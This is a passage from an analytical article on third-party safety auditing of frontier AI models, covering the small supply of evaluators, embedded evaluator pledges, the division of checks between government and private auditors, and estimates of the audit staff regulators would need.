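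Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. This matches the European accounting study, in which companies just above the audit threshold chose cheaper auditors. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are only for show.

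### A few hundred qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart had far fewer resources.

These figures are from around the start of 2026 and may have risen since. But even a larger total would overstate the supply of auditors, because evaluators specialize. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks, and neither can readily do the other's work. Government staff may not be available for private audits either. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues would widen the range of skills further to include privacy, mental health, and the incentives inside AI companies.

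Eight organizations, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard requires that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and that their payment not depend on the result. Conventional security auditing is more mature, so developers could hire existing firms to test ordinary computer security, though these firms have less experience with attacks aimed specifically at AI models.

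### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

One of the main faults of model tests is that they show a model at a single moment. An embedded evaluator with continuing access could fix this, for example by learning of a new internal model before employees start using it, or noticing that a team has skipped a promised test. This is part of what AAL-3 requires. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticize them. They would at least not work for the company they evaluate, unlike the FAA's delegates at Boeing.

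No American law in force obliges either company to keep its pledge. So far, California's official follow-up has been the expert study of compulsory embedding that Governor Newsom ordered, which produced a report in November. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation.

This kind of pledge could mean one visitor with a desk or a team with access to every model. To judge how far the companies have gone, outsiders need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

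### Which checks should governments do themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the checking in nine regulated fields, including aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, large online platforms and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each field, the comparison covers who writes the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

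Government bodies tended to do more of this work when failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive, and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, officials were heavily involved in all three steps. Private bodies did most of the work for radio devices, which are numerous and much less dangerous.

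The researchers apply this pattern to AI as follows:

| Check | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that need access to a model's inner workings, or that concern critical risks such as weapons | Government staff or auditors that government appoints | The results are sensitive and there are few standard methods |
| Standard tests of a model's answers | Private auditors under government oversight | The tests are cheaper and need little secret information |
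| Governance audits and most security audits | Private auditors under government oversight | Other industries already have suitable methods and auditors |

This is a sensible division, but the comparison describes what regulators do without measuring whether any of the nine systems prevented harm. Some of its measures are also rough. For example, it rates uncertainty about risks partly by the number of pages in international standards, and public concern by the number of Google News results.

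A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of government staff for AI audits, according to one estimate. The estimate applies the number of officials per billion dollars of revenue in other industries to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200 staff, and the ratio for aviation gives 600 to 900.

Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of checking required. If the industry's revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 staff, even if the same companies released the same number of models. The estimates for other fields also leave out some staff. The figure for company accounts counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission but none of the PCAOB's own staff.

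### Applying the workload formula

A better estimate starts from the staff that each part of a full check would need. Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits for those numbers. Their answers for a high-risk future add up to between about 1,100 and 9,100 person-days per model, counting 20 working days a month. Four kinds of test account for nearly three-quarters of the low total and almost nine-tenths of the high one, because the experts thought each could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. In two of them, specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The other two study how people use the model and how it affects society.

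The experts gave their answers in early 2024 and were very unsure of them. Adding up all the low answers and all the high ones also exaggerates the range. Still, the totals give some idea of what a thorough review would involve. The formula from the start then needs these assumptions:

| Assumption | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 20 | The likely number under the main duties in the American laws |
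| Major releases per developer per year | 2 | 4 | Assumed: one every six months or every three |
| Person-days per review | 150 | 3,000 | Low: a $300,000 AAL-1 audit at $2,000 per person-day. High: assumed, between the experts' two totals |
| Working days per person per year | 200 | 200 | Assumed, as in the earlier examples |
| **Staff needed** | **7.5** | **1,200** | Developers × releases × person-days ÷ working days |

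The range is very wide, but the number of companies explains only a small part of it. Going from five developers to 20 multiplies the work by four, while going from a light review to a thorough one multiplies it by 20:

| Developers and releases | Staff for light reviews | Staff for thorough reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, 2 releases each | 7.5 | 150 |
| 5 developers, 4 releases each | 15 | 300 |
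| 20 developers, 2 releases each | 30 | 600 |
| 20 developers, 4 releases each | 60 | 1,200 |

Thorough reviews of five developers that each release four models a year would take 300 people. The chemical security program had about 100 inspectors for 3,200 sites. An AI regulator could therefore need a much larger staff to oversee very few companies.

Those 300 people would about equal the whole field at the start of 2026, and they would need the right mix of skills. If a tenth of each review required biosecurity experts, the five developers would need 30 of them, and software testers could not take their place.

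Timing makes the shortage worse. The formula spreads the work evenly over the year, but a developer wants its review finished before a release. To complete 3,000 person-days in six weeks, an auditor needs 100 people at once. If two developers plan releases in the same month, their reviews need 200 people, some of whom may have little to do a month later.

Auditors can save time when a new model differs little from one they have already reviewed. If each developer had one thorough review a year and the other three each took a tenth of the time, five developers would need about 98 staff instead of 300. But someone has to verify that the new model is similar, or developers will have a reason to describe large changes as small ones. Automated tests could reduce the work further, although auditors would then need more computing power.

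Dividing the work between government and private auditors does not reduce the total. Under the division Stein and colleagues propose, government would probably do the two kinds of specialist testing for dangerous behaviour, which account for roughly 40 percent of the experts' totals, or about 120 of the 300 staff. Government would also need people to supervise the private auditors.

A smaller office could limit itself to back-checks. Repeating one full review per developer each year would take 75 people. Repeating only the most important tests would take fewer people, but they would have to be among the best in the field.

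### If the thresholds fall

The number of companies would matter more if legislators lowered the thresholds. If training a model of a given ability comes to require less computing power, a threshold based on computing power would miss some dangerous models unless legislators lowered it. Suppose a new threshold covered 100 developers, each with two major releases a year. Reviewing every release thoroughly would take 3,000 people, which is clearly impossible with today's supply of reviewers.

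Tiering would make this more manageable. If the five most advanced developers kept their four thorough reviews a year and the other 95 had two light ones, the total would be about 443 staff, with only 143 of them needed for the 95 smaller developers. But the regulator would have to sort developers correctly, which could itself require some testing. Moving five of the 95 into the top tier would add about 290 staff, twice the number needed for light reviews of all 95.
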